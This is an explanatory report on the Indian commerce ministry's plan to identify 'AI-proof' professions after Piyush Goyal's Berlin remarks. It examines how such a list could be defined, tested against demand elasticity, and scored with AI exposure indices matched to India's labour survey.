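# India's search for "AI-proof" work: the commerce ministry's plan and how such a list can be made and judged

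## What the minister announced

On Friday 23 October 2026, India's commerce and industry minister, Piyush Goyal, told an audience in Berlin that his ministry had started to identify "AI-proof" professions. He used the term for work that artificial intelligence (AI) can at most make more efficient, without necessarily replacing people. The fields he named were handicrafts, handloom (cloth woven on hand-operated looms), culinary arts and tourism.

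The worry behind the plan is mostly about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that learns patterns from large amounts of text, images and computer code and produces new material of the same kind on request. Writing, programming and customer service were among the first kinds of work it could do, and India sells all three abroad. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, warned of "irreversible job losses" in technology services if the country did not act in time.

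Discussions of AI and jobs use three units of work. A task is a single piece of work, such as tying a broken thread. An occupation is a type of job made up of tasks, such as weaver. A sector is a branch of the economy that employs people in many occupations. The handloom sector, for example, employs weavers, dyers, designers, bookkeepers and sales staff, and AI may affect each of them differently. Goyal spoke first of "professions" and moments later of "sectors".

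### The remarks in Berlin

Goyal had gone to Germany to talk about trade. His official programme for 22 to 24 October centred on the Berlin Global Dialogue, a conference of policymakers and business leaders, and included talks with German ministers and officials, according to Prokerala's *Piyush Goyal to visit Germany, Netherlands to boost trade, investment ties* (2026). He made the remarks about AI at a separate meeting with Indian science and technology researchers and students in Germany. Almost everything on record about the plan comes from two reports of those remarks, by the Indian news agencies PTI and ANI. PTI's report ran as The New Indian Express' *Commerce ministry identifying AI-proof professions, sectors where India can take global lead* (2026), and ANI's as webindia123's *Piyush Goyal asks ministry to identify AI-proof professions* (2026).

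In both, Goyal says that he got his ministry to "start working on what are the AI-proof professions" because "we have to plan as a nation for so many millions of people". He then asked in which sectors AI can "at max add to efficiency, not necessarily replace", which is the question the ministry is to answer. Both agencies added "human workforce" in brackets after "replace". The only definition of "AI-proof" on record is therefore a spoken question that the agencies completed, and its "not necessarily" leaves room for some replacement.

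Asked about the aim of the exercise, Goyal said India could lead the world in several areas, including the four fields. PTI and ANI both paraphrase that list. Of the four, only handicraft and handloom appear in a direct quotation, and he said only of them that "no amount of AI can replace that". He based this claim on the traditional skills that many Indians acquire. For cooking and tourism, the agencies report that traditional skills and human creativity remain important and that India could lead. That is a weaker claim, because a country can lead the world in an industry while machines take over much of its work.

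In the same answer, Goyal said that India had "some very special strengths", which the government would focus on and develop to give the country's 1.4 billion people a better life. Neither agency reported an estimate of how many people the four fields employ or could employ.

Someone also asked Goyal about incentives for such sectors. According to webindia123, he expected a mix of initiatives, "some privately led, some government led, some people led, some opportunity led", depending on the needs and opportunities in each area. The report mentions no scheme, budget or responsible office.

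Goyal also wanted to know what would bring Indian researchers and engineers home, and a good part of the conversation was about that. He had been surprised to learn that they cared about the research environment as well as money. His post on X about the meeting, quoted in Free Press Journal's *Piyush Goyal Meets Indian Researchers, Students In Berlin, Assures Support For Innovation* (2026), promised the researchers' startups a place at trade fairs and did not mention AI. The coverage does not establish whether the instruction he described to the students is a large project or a small task for a few officials.

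### What the headlines made of it

The headline of Hindustan Times' *Piyush Goyal identifies India's 'AI-proof' sectors* (2026) is ambiguous. Its opening words could mean that the sectors are settled, but according to the rest, the ministry is still working on the jobs that AI cannot replace. Two Hindi headlines describe the work as still to come. In an article for the daily Amar Ujala whose title means *Professions Not Affected by AI Will Be Identified*, Rajkishor (2026) wrote that the ministry now has the job. In an article for Moneycontrol's Hindi edition whose title means *The Commerce Ministry Will Identify AI-Proof Professions*, Tripathi (2026) wrote of professions that AI will affect less.

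These wordings differ in meaning. If AI makes a profession more efficient, it affects that profession, so the Amar Ujala headline goes further than Goyal did. "Less vulnerable", the phrase both news agencies used, is a weaker claim because it allows for degrees. The Amar Ujala summary also presents a forecast as a government commitment. Goyal had asked where people would keep their jobs despite AI, but the summary says the government will try to use AI to make people in these professions more efficient rather than replace them. That would be a policy on how employers use AI, and Goyal's quoted words include no such policy.

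Searches up to early December 2026 found no list, method or timetable, and no published reaction to the plan. They did not cover replies to questions in Parliament, where Indian ministries often first describe work in progress. At a conference in New Delhi on 29 October, Goyal talked about a different kind of job, recalling what Germany's foreign minister had told him about demand for labour. Hindustan Times used the remark as its headline, *Germany needs over 90,000 Indian workers every year* (2026).

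### His other statements on AI and jobs

For more than a year before Berlin, Goyal had been telling audiences that AI would not cost India jobs. The Tribune reported from his visit to Britain in June 2025 that India was not concerned about AI causing job losses. At an industry event in Delhi that September, he urged government decision-makers to use tools such as ChatGPT and said he had told officials to install the latest versions, according to Storyboard18's *Piyush Goyal calls AI a job creator* (2025).

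Goyal made this case at greatest length in Mumbai in June 2026, where he said that "this AI ghost will also cool down" and that AI "will ultimately become a job creator for India". As evidence, he cited the Y2K problem of the late 1990s, when many computers stored years as two digits and companies feared that their systems would fail on 1 January 2000. Indian software firms won much of the repair work, and Goyal said the industry "never looked back". He expected AI to create similar demand for people to build applications, monitor systems and clean up after hackers. He also warned listeners to check every line that an AI tool writes. The Free Press Journal reported the speech in *‘AI Will Become Job Creator For India, Not A Threat’*.

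The Mumbai forecast and the Berlin plan are compatible. AI could raise the total number of jobs while particular occupations shrink, and the people who lose work may not be the ones new employers want. The Y2K jobs went to programmers, and a clerk or weaver who loses an income to software or machinery cannot easily take up network security. A government that expects a net gain in jobs therefore still has reason to ask which occupations will last. Goyal's advice did change between June, when he said in Mumbai that India "need not be worried", and October, when he said in Berlin that the nation had to plan. The reports of the two occasions contain no job numbers for either position.

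The claim about handloom also resembles an earlier one. Goyal said at the Viva Tech fair in Paris on 18 June 2026 that AI can never replace human intelligence, values, culture and traditions, according to Prokerala's *India is a compelling case for world on AI* (2026). Four months later he applied much the same belief to two trades, when by his own account the ministry had only begun its work. This belief is best read as his starting assumption, which the ministry's study may or may not support.

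On 15 October, eight days before the Berlin meeting, he spoke at the centenary conclave of SRCC, a commerce college in Delhi, and asked young people to embrace emerging technologies and keep upgrading their skills, according to Odisha Diary's *Union Minister of Commerce and Industry Piyush Goyal Calls on Youth* (2026). Prokerala's *AI, digital technologies can empower MSMEs, startups and exporters* (2026) reports that in July he had discussed with Google how AI could help small firms, startups and exporters. For a craft business that sells abroad, this is the assistance half of his "AI-proof" idea, in which software helps find the buyer and a person still makes the goods.

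### The workforce he has to plan for

Indian statistics use the units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so India's population of 1.4 billion is 140 crore. Roughly 60 crore of them work. The standard source on their work is the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS), in which interviewers from the statistics ministry ask households across the country about each member's work and earnings.

Farming was still by far the largest employer in 2025, with more than four in ten workers. Construction, manufacturing, and the combined category of trade, hotels and restaurants each employed a little over one in ten. The kind of office work that generative AI does best is a small share of employment, though it includes many of the better-paid jobs.

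More than half of India's workers are self-employed. They run their own farm, shop or workshop, or work without pay in a family one. The others earn a regular wage or salary or do casual labour, often by the day. Informal work is a wider category that includes jobs without social security or similar protection, as well as work in small unregistered businesses. By most estimates, it makes up more than four-fifths of employment.

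In India, being "replaced" can mean losing income rather than a job. A factory that installs a machine may dismiss a worker, and the loss shows up in the employment figures. If a self-employed weaver's customers switch to cheaper machine-made cloth, the weaver sells and earns less, but the survey may still count the weaver as working.

The four fields Goyal named also leave out most of the country's large employers. Farming and construction together account for more than half of all workers, and his criterion, as he worded it, would not exclude them. A chatbot cannot lay bricks, transplant rice or weave a sari. Handloom, handicrafts, cooking and tourism are all fields in which he thinks India can lead the world, which is a natural concern for a trade minister but a separate matter from whether AI can do the work.

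Elsewhere in the government, NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025) proposes a national mission, Digital ShramSetu, that would use AI, blockchain and immersive learning to give informal workers skills and access to services. The mission would bring technology to workers wherever they are now, whereas Goyal's plan is to identify work that technology will not take over.

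### Which ministry controls what

The commerce and industry ministry has strong powers over trade and fairly few over the four fields themselves.

| Ministry | Responsibilities that bear on the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Commerce and Industry | Foreign trade policy, trade agreements, export promotion, industrial policy, rules on foreign investment, patents and geographical indications (legal rights to sell a product under a place name) |
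| Textiles | Handloom and handicrafts, including the export promotion councils for both |
| Tourism | Promotion of travel to and within India; the institutes of hotel management, where many professional cooks train |
| Labour and Employment | Labour law, social security, job-matching services and the official list of occupations |
| Skill Development and Entrepreneurship | Vocational training and apprenticeships |
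| Statistics and Programme Implementation | The PLFS |

Goyal's ministry can therefore negotiate a lower tariff on Indian carpets or protect the name of a regional weave, but a weaver who wants a new loom or a pension has to go to another part of government. Goyal was also textiles minister from 2021 to 2024. No single ministry covers cooking. The tourism ministry oversees training for hotel cooks, the food safety regulator is under the health ministry, and a roadside stall deals mainly with its municipality.

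The labour and skills ministries were already working on AI and employment. Business Standard's *Labour Minister Mandaviya calls for continuous reskilling amid AI boom* (2026) reported in September that the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, had called for continuous reskilling and for talks between employers and workers about new technology. His ministry had received a question about an idea similar to "AI-proof" work on 18 December 2025, ten months before Berlin. Vikramjit Singh Sahney, a member of the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the government had studied likely job losses from AI and whether it planned measures for "AI-resilient job creation". The Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2025) opens with his question. The skills ministry has joined Google Cloud and a state university in Meerut in a pilot that will give students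 personalised AI tutors, according to HRKatha.

NITI Aayog had complained in its jobs roadmap that India's AI training efforts were "spread thin across numerous ministries and agencies", and it asked for a single national mission. A list of "AI-proof" professions from the commerce ministry would add another separate effort unless other ministries take part. Their help would matter from the start, because the labour ministry maintains the official list of occupations and the statistics ministry runs the survey that counts the people in them.

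## Deciding what counts as AI-proof

Goyal's spoken question did not specify what the list will contain, how long an entry must remain AI-proof, or what keeps people doing the work. Officials have to settle these points before they measure anything, because the same occupation can qualify or fail to qualify depending on the answers.

### The unit and the time horizon

In July 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could perform 9–17% of the tasks that Indians outside farming now do. It put only 8–12% of their jobs at serious risk of being replaced and expected AI to complement workers in another 42–48%, according to IANS's *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool* (2026). These figures could fairly support either the claim that AI threatens about a tenth of these jobs or the claim that it will change at least half of them.

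The bank also expected less direct disruption in manufacturing, because so much of the work is physical. But a whole sector is too broad to judge this way. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, describes Hyundai's car plant near Chennai, where AI-assisted scanning checks car bodies and inspectors interpret the defects it flags. A list that counted manufacturing as AI-proof would include those inspectors and the plant's bookkeepers. Occupations are more practical entries, since official surveys count people by occupation and training courses prepare them for one, but judging whether an occupation is AI-proof still has to start from its tasks.

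Any claim that a job is AI-proof also needs a time limit. The World Economic Forum reported in 2020 that machines did 33% of work and predicted 47% by 2025, but its 2023 report put the figure at only 34%. *AI Adoption*, a 2024 discussion paper from the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila, uses these figures to show how far the use of AI lags behind what it can do. A sixteen-year-old who learns a trade hopes to make a living from it for forty years, but nobody can promise that it will be safe from AI for that long. A five-year forecast is more realistic, since it is long enough to matter to a support scheme and short enough for officials to check.

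### Four kinds of protection

Work stays with people for four main reasons. AI may be unable to do it, or may cost more than a worker. Buyers may want a person to do it, or the law may require one.

Gaps in what AI can do close as models improve. In 2024 Takshashila listed accented speech among the things speech recognition failed to pick up. Ravindran and colleagues report that two years later voice software was taking over password resets and order queries in Indian call centres. Practitioners say the software still does badly when callers mix Hindi with English or raise several problems at once. Nobody has published a rigorous test of these weaknesses, so it is hard to say how long they will protect workers.

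The cost of AI can protect a job, as it does in legal research. Reliable work on Indian case law requires the most advanced models, which are expensive to run across thousands of small law practices. But prices can fall quickly. The Indian company Sarvam AI, which trained its model on subsidised computing power, charges $0.80 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against about $4.50 for a small OpenAI model. If a model at Sarvam's price becomes reliable on case law, the junior lawyers who do this research will lose that protection. Higher wages can also end it by making AI cheaper in comparison, which is a problem for a government that wants "AI-proof" work to pay better.

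Some customers want to deal with a person. Practitioners in Indian finance largely agreed that sales of large loans and expensive insurance fall when an AI voice agent replaces the human caller, though Ravindran and colleagues found no audited figures for the drop. Aiyar (2026), in *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, writes that bots are calling customers and closing loans at the lender Bajaj Finance. Both accounts can be true if the bots sell smaller loans. But customers may get used to bots, and a lender that saves on staff can offer a lower rate to those who accept one.

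A law can protect jobs from AI only until someone changes it. The Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a driver to keep "effective control" of a vehicle, which legal commentators read as ruling out driverless cars. The transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has said he will never allow such cars because 80 lakh (8 million) drivers would lose their jobs, though Takshashila quotes him as promising this for "as long as I am there".

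Several protections can cover the same task, and AI replaces the worker only when all of them are gone. Takshashila puts tasks through a similar series of filters, one of which multiplies the chance of a mistake by the harm it would do. When the result is high, users want a person who can catch the mistake. This helps explain why buyers or lawmakers insist on a human for some work and not for other work. Applied to India's software industry, the filters show AI replacing people in routine system monitoring but assisting them in writing code.

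### The IIT Madras white paper

The IIT Madras paper is the most detailed recent attempt to sort Indian work in this way. It comes from the institute's Centre for Responsible AI, headed by Balaraman Ravindran. IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026) summarised the paper on 26 October, three days after Goyal spoke in Berlin.

Ravindran and colleagues separate four levels: task, job, occupation and labour-market outcome. A job here is the bundle of tasks that one worker routinely does in one role, and an occupation groups similar jobs across employers, as in NCO-2015, India's official list. A labour-market outcome is the total change in employment, wages or working conditions across an occupation or sector. Employers decide at the job and occupation levels which tasks to combine and how many people they need. Commentators often skip these two levels, for example when they conclude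 that radiologists will lose their jobs because AI can read a CT scan.

The paper then divides jobs into two regimes. In the first, AI performs most of the routine tasks and a person checks the results or handles exceptions. In the second, a person still leads the work and uses AI as a tool. The regimes have seven sub-types, four of which correspond to the four protections.

| Sub-type | Indian example | Protection for the worker |
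| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a. Cheap, "good-enough" AI | Routine support calls, tax bookkeeping | None |
| 1b. Advanced AI that may be too expensive | Legal research, sorting of CT and MRI scans | Cost |
| 1c. Rollback after too much automation | None yet; the case is Klarna, a Swedish firm | Poor quality brings some people back |
| 1d. Work that people should not do | Sewer cleaning | None; removing people is the aim |
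| 2a. Human touch and judgement | Sales of large loans | Buyers want a person |
| 2b. Law and the cost of error | Audit sign-off, driving | The law requires a person |
| 2c. Capability gap | Courtroom advocacy | AI cannot do the work |

The most detailed numbers concern call centres, but they don't support the cost gap claimed in the text. Ravindran and colleagues use industry price guides to put a human agent at ₹8–20 a minute with overheads and a managed voice service at ₹4–9. They say the human costs four to five times as much, but their own ranges suggest about twice as much, and an agent at ₹8 is cheaper than a voice service at ₹9. They also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer query it resolves, more than many offshore human agents cost. Some call-centre work could therefore become protected again because people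 would be cheaper than AI.

Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. By May 2025 its chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company was recruiting people again for disputes and complex cases. It hired them on flexible, "Uber-style" terms rather than bringing back the old jobs.

Sewer cleaning shows why surviving human work should not always be treated as a success. In 2013, India banned people from entering sewers and septic tanks to clean them by hand, yet government figures record 498 deaths of workers cleaning them between January 2019 and June 2026. Chennai's water board has used robots since April 2024 and reported that more than 5,000 manholes and drains were cleaned in the first year. The robots usually cost more up front than labourers. An official who looked only for physical work that machines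 do not do cheaply might put sewer cleaning on the "AI-proof" list.

Ravindran and colleagues acknowledge that their illustrative examples are not a representative sample, that the sub-types overlap, and that much of the evidence comes from vendors and practitioners. They call the classification a "structured hypothesis" for later testing. The biggest gap for Goyal's purposes is informal work, since the paper draws almost entirely on registered firms. In informal trades, the researchers expect AI to affect workers indirectly, through prices, local demand, access to credit and the platforms that assign gig work. A self-employed weaver could lose income in any of these ways even if AI changed none of the tasks involved in weaving.

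Even so, the framework makes a bare list of professions hard to defend. Chartered accountancy includes bookkeeping, which cheap software increasingly does, and signing audits, which the rules reserve for a human accountant. Suppose software takes over four-fifths of the work of each of ten accountants. The remaining work would fill two full-time jobs, so eight of the ten could lose their jobs even though the profession still included tasks that only a human may do.

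Exposure to AI also depends on seniority. In a survey of 750 personnel managers that the paper cites, AI already did 37% of entry-level tasks in India, against 33% worldwide. Beginners learn judgement from such tasks, so an occupation can look secure for experienced workers while it closes to newcomers. Each entry on a list would need to state the occupation, the tasks and level of experience covered, and what is expected to protect that work from AI.

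### Why higher efficiency can still cut jobs

Goyal's criterion was that AI can at most add to efficiency, but workers in an occupation that meets it can still lose their jobs. If each worker produces more and customers buy no more than before, the employer needs fewer workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that productivity gains can raise or reduce employment, depending on whether demand keeps pace.

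Economists distinguish the displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks, from the productivity effect, in which lower costs expand output and create demand for labour. A rise in efficiency does not show which effect is larger. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), output per worker rises whether AI complements labour or substitutes for it. The displacement effect was larger for industrial robots in the United States. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points.

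The balance depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose 100 workers each make 100 pieces a month, and a piece sells for ₹100. An AI tool raises output per worker by 25%, to 125 pieces. That is within the 15–30% range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for most experiments in real workplaces. Each piece now takes 80% of the labour it took before (100/125). If labour is the only cost and the employer passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 20%, to ₹80.

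If the elasticity is a constant *e*, a 20% price cut multiplies sales by (100/80)^*e*, or 1.25^*e*. Dividing that by 1.25, the factor by which output per worker grows, gives the factor by which employment changes. Multiplying 20% by the elasticity would give only a rough figure for the rise in sales, because each small price cut adds to sales that earlier cuts have already raised.

| Price elasticity | Pieces sold (10,000 before) | Workers needed (100 before) | Change in employment |
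| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11,180 | 89 | about −11% |
| 1 | 12,500 | 100 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 13,975 | 112 | about +12% |

The same gain in efficiency can therefore destroy or create a tenth of the jobs. The example also assumes that the tool is free, that wages and hours stay the same, and that only the price changes what customers buy. Small departures from such assumptions can change the result. If materials account for half the cost, the price falls by only 10%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 17%, which is less than the rise in output per worker, so employment falls by about 6% instead of rising by 12%. The same happens if labour is the only cost but the employer keeps half the saving.

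Elasticity also differs between a single workshop and its trade. When one workshop cuts its price, its sales may rise sharply because it can take customers from its neighbours. When all the workshops buy the same tool, they can all grow only if customers buy more of the product overall, so officials need the elasticity for the whole trade.

The example also assumes that the tool helps workers but cannot do the job without them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) treats this as a separate condition for growth, so demand has to respond to price and human skill also has to be hard to replace. In its illustration, doubling the efficiency of the technological part of the work raises output by only a third, because the human part limits the gain.

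*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption and simulates a labour market in which AI can fill posts itself. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple calculation gives 12% more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. The loss nearly disappears at elasticities of 4 and 8, when firms grow enough to absorb both people and AI. Because the market is artificial, these results are weak evidence of the size of any loss in India, but they do show that a favourable elasticity does not guarantee more jobs once AI can work alone. In the 1.5 case, reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost employment than layoffs do, so a ministry that tracked only dismissals would miss most of the loss.

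### A definition that can fail

A usable definition of "AI-proof" has to specify what result would prove the label wrong. For example, an occupation could be called "AI-proof" for a specified five-year period if AI and other machines do not reduce either the total hours people in India work in it or their inflation-adjusted hourly earnings by more than 10%.

The definition uses hours because headcount would miss a self-employed worker who loses customers. It also uses earnings, because that person may work the same hours for less money. It includes machines without AI, since a worker who loses customers to an ordinary motor needs a new income just as much. Five years and 10% are matters of judgement. A small occupation may need a wider margin because a household survey reaches few of its members, but the ministry should fix the figures before it sees the results.

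The list also needs a rule for deciding whether AI caused a loss of work. Suppose hours in an occupation fall by 15% while the machine-made share of its market rises from 30% to 45%. The entry has failed unless the ministry can show that something else caused the loss. If the machine-made share has not changed and a foreign tariff has shut out exports, the workers still need help, but the occupation may still be AI-proof.

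Officials can start with the PLFS, which Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used in *India's Jobs in Transition* to track employment by occupation from 2018 to 2025. They found that employment grew, but much of the increase was in agricultural self-employment and low-skill work outside farming, which is another reason not to rely on headcounts.

To put an occupation on the list, officials would have to carry out six tests:

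1. Break the occupation into tasks, estimate the hours that each takes, and use exposure scores to find the tasks that current AI could do or speed up.
2. Compare the full cost of AI or a machine with the cost of a worker for each task, including the cost of robots for manual work, and repeat the comparison as prices change.
3. Check what buyers do when a cheaper machine-made product or automated service is on sale beside the human one. Their answers to a survey are weaker evidence.
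4. Read the law to see which tasks it reserves for people and how many people it requires.
5. Estimate the price elasticity for the whole trade and the share of any saving that reaches customers.
6. Record hours, earnings and the number of new entrants at the start, then measure them again every year.

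## Scoring occupations with existing measures

An exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Indian economists have already matched several sets of scores to the PLFS. *The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) includes the matching table and code with its results, so the commerce ministry could score every broad group of occupations in India without building anything new. The scores are useful for identifying the office jobs that AI is most able to do. They are much less useful for the manual and personal work that Goyal named, because most manual jobs have low scores that barely differ.

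### How the measures work

Most of the measures rely on O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It describes about 1,000 American occupations and their roughly 19,000 tasks, and lists the abilities each occupation requires, such as written comprehension or physical strength.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the oldest index still in common use in 2021. They chose ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, and asked people online how closely each was related to 52 human abilities. They added up the answers for each ability to get its exposure. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight on those that matter most in the job. On this measure, an accounts clerk scores far above a construction labourer. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, they adapted the index to language models.

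Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock looked at tasks instead of abilities in a 2024 article in the journal *Science*. Their raters, who included both people and the language model GPT-4, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task is directly exposed (E1) if the model could do this alone, and indirectly exposed (E2) if it would need extra software around it. The usual version of the score counts an indirectly exposed task as half a task:

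exposure = (E1 tasks + 0.5 × E2 tasks) ÷ all tasks

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 4 are directly exposed and another 6 are exposed with extra software. Its score is (4 + 0.5 × 6) ÷ 20 = 0.35. This does not mean AI would save 35% of the working time or replace 35% of the workers, because the formula leaves out how long each task takes and what employers would do with the time saved.

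The weight of 0.5 is also an assumption. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a scenario in which about half of the technically possible software connections come into use in the near term. The occupation in the example would score 0.2 if none did and 0.5 if all did. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) reports that AI agents, which can operate other software on their own, came into wide use at work around January 2026, so a weight of 0.5 is now probably too low for office work.

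The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, published a new version of its index in 2025. Pawel Gmyrek and his co-authors used detailed task data from Poland, a survey of workers and expert judgement to score the occupations in ISCO-08, the international list. They also sorted exposed occupations into four "gradients", from least to most exposed. The ILO index is the easiest of the three to use in India, because NCO-2015 follows ISCO-08 and the scores need no conversion from American job codes.

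All three indices are judgements about what AI could do, but Microsoft and Anthropic have records of what people ask it to do. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. A language model classified each conversation twice using a list of 332 work activities from O\*NET, once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. If someone asks how to mend a leaking pipe, the user's goal is to repair plumbing, but the AI's action is to explain a procedure.

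An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of the conversations. Its contribution is the product of three numbers: how often the AI completed the request, how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and how important the activity is to the occupation. If those are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the activity adds 0.04. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score from user goals and another from AI actions, then average them. The average has a 0.73 correlation with Eloundou's index, although the older index underrated some office occupations, including proofreaders and software developers.

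Anthropic's Economic Index similarly matches conversations with its chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks, and later editions added measures of success and exposure scores for occupations. Ahmed and colleagues compared its 2026 data with the older indices and found correlations of 0.76 with Felten's and 0.84 with Eloundou's. The forecasts of what AI could do therefore match actual use fairly well. But each company's data cover only its own products, and they miss workers who don't use AI themselves but lose customers to a firm that does.

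### Transferring the scores to India

Mishra applied Felten's, Eloundou's and the ILO's scores to the PLFS for 2025. An official who wanted to repeat the exercise would go through these steps:

1. Convert the two American indices to ISCO-08 with a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one list of occupations to those of another. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one. The ILO index skips this step.
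2. Average the scores of the detailed occupations within each three-digit ISCO-08 group. Mishra weighted the American scores by American employment and gave the ILO's detailed occupations equal weight.
3. Copy each group's score to the NCO-2015 group with the same code. The two lists correspond one to one at three digits, which gives 130 groups.
4. Put the indices on a common scale by subtracting each one's average across the 130 groups and dividing by its standard deviation.
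5. Attach the scores to the people in the PLFS, which records occupations at three digits. Mishra's sample had 449,041 workers aged 15–65, and the match covered all of the employment they represent.
6. Use the survey's weights to estimate national figures. For a sector, average the scores of its occupations in proportion to the number of people in each.

The last step, averaging scores across a sector, can hide highly exposed jobs. Suppose that 60% of a sector's workers make goods and score 0.1, 30% sell them and score 0.4, and 10% keep the accounts and score 0.7. The sector's average is 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.25, which looks safe even though one worker in ten has a highly exposed job. Ahmed and colleagues used such averages to rank India's non-farm industries. Finance, real estate, information technology and professional services ranked as the most exposed, while construction, mining and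 manufacturing were among the least.

Comparisons with earlier years need a second crosswalk, because the PLFS used an older list of occupations, NCO-2004, until 2020–21. The official table links the two lists only at six digits, which is finer than the survey's codes, so Ahmed and colleagues made and published a three-digit version. They divided workers by proportion where the new list had split a group, and merged some groups by hand.

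The indices rank Indian occupations in much the same order. Mishra found a rank correlation of 0.92 between Felten's index and Eloundou's, and of 0.81 to 0.83 between each of those and the ILO's. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relation.

This agreement is less useful for an "AI-proof" list than it looks, because much of it probably comes from the contrast between desk work and manual work, which any sensible index would capture. About 55% of the workers in Mishra's data are in farming or elementary occupations (simple manual jobs such as cleaning and carrying loads), and these have essentially no exposure on any of the three indices. The ministry has to choose among jobs near the bottom of the scale, where small differences in score may mean nothing. It should recalculate the correlations for manual groups alone before treating one group as safer than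 another. The scores also cover only what software such as a chatbot can do, so workers in a low-scoring job could still be replaced by other machines, as a weaver can be by a power loom.

### Telling replacement from assistance

Ahmed and colleagues point out that exposure scores do not show whether AI would replace workers or help them. Researchers who publish separate figures for replacement and assistance have added assumptions to the scores, and these differ from study to study.

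Researchers often use cut-offs. They count an occupation as replaceable if AI can do most of its tasks, and as assisted if AI can do only some of them. This rule is rough because an employer can combine the remaining tasks of several jobs, as in the example of the ten accountants.

For its 2023 index, the ILO also measured how much exposure varies between the tasks of an occupation. For example, two occupations can both have an average score of 0.5, but in one every task scores close to 0.5, while in the other half of the tasks score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Workers in the second occupation keep a core of tasks that AI can do little of. The ILO treated a high average with little variation as a sign of automation, and a low average with wide variation as a sign of assistance.

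Carlo Pizzinelli and co-authors at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) proposed another adjustment in 2023. They started from Felten's index and gave each occupation a second score, for complementarity, based on O\*NET's descriptions of working conditions and training. This score is higher if the job involves face-to-face contact, responsibility for other people or mistakes with serious consequences. The higher the complementarity, the more they reduced the exposure. Judges and telemarketers both work with language all day, but the adjustment reduces exposure more for judges, because society is unlikely to let software sentence people. It accounts for some of the protection that comes from law and from buyers who want to deal with a person. Applying it to India means assuming that these conditions will last and that they are the same there as in the United States.

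Microsoft's data offer a more direct clue. If an occupation's activities appear mainly as user goals, people are using AI to help with the work, and if they appear mainly as AI actions, the AI is doing the work itself. Tomlinson and colleagues found that AI was more likely to assist in fields with a lot of physical work, such as food preparation and repair, and more likely to perform tasks directly in media and finance.

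Dominski and colleagues come closest to what an "AI-proof" list needs. They split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had language models from three companies rate each one. The models estimated the share of a task's time that AI could save (A) and the share that it could complete to a professional standard without a person (B). They also estimated the share on which people keep an advantage (C) because the work takes physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement that is hard to write down. For A and B, the models produced one estimate for the technology alone and another that allowed for costs, rules and how organisations work, and the researchers used the more cautious of the two. The exposure score is the average of A, B and 100 − C.

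Averaging loses information that the ministry would want to keep. If A is 60, B is 30 and C is 50, the score is (60 + 30 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 47. If A is 50, B is 45 and C is 45, the score is the same, but AI can complete 50% more of the work without help. An official should therefore look at the three numbers separately and worry most about occupations with a high B and a low C.

Dominski and colleagues also examined employment in exposed US occupations between early 2023 and mid-2026. Total employment did not fall in occupations whose exposure rose more, relative to the others, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise in exposure on the 100-point scale. Unemployment among young people who had held such jobs did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more staff. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the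 change, and other studies attribute it partly to remote work or to a slump in the technology sector that began before ChatGPT. On this evidence, high exposure scores have so far been poor predictors of total job losses but are more useful as a warning to people about to enter an occupation.

### Why the national estimates differ

Published estimates of the share of jobs that AI could replace in India and similar countries range from 2.9% to 12%. They differ partly because the researchers counted different groups of people.

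| Estimate | Workers counted | Replacement | Assistance | Little affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | India, outside farming | 8–12% | 42–48% | The rest |
| Mehta and colleagues | India, all workers | 2.9% | 20.2% | 76.9% |
| World Bank, 2026 | Low- and middle-income countries, all workers | 4.5% | 16.2% | 79.3% |

The Indian figures for all workers come from *GenAI and the Future of Work in India* (Mehta, Awasthi and Mehta, 2025), which applied the ILO's scores to the PLFS for 2023–24. The international figures come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

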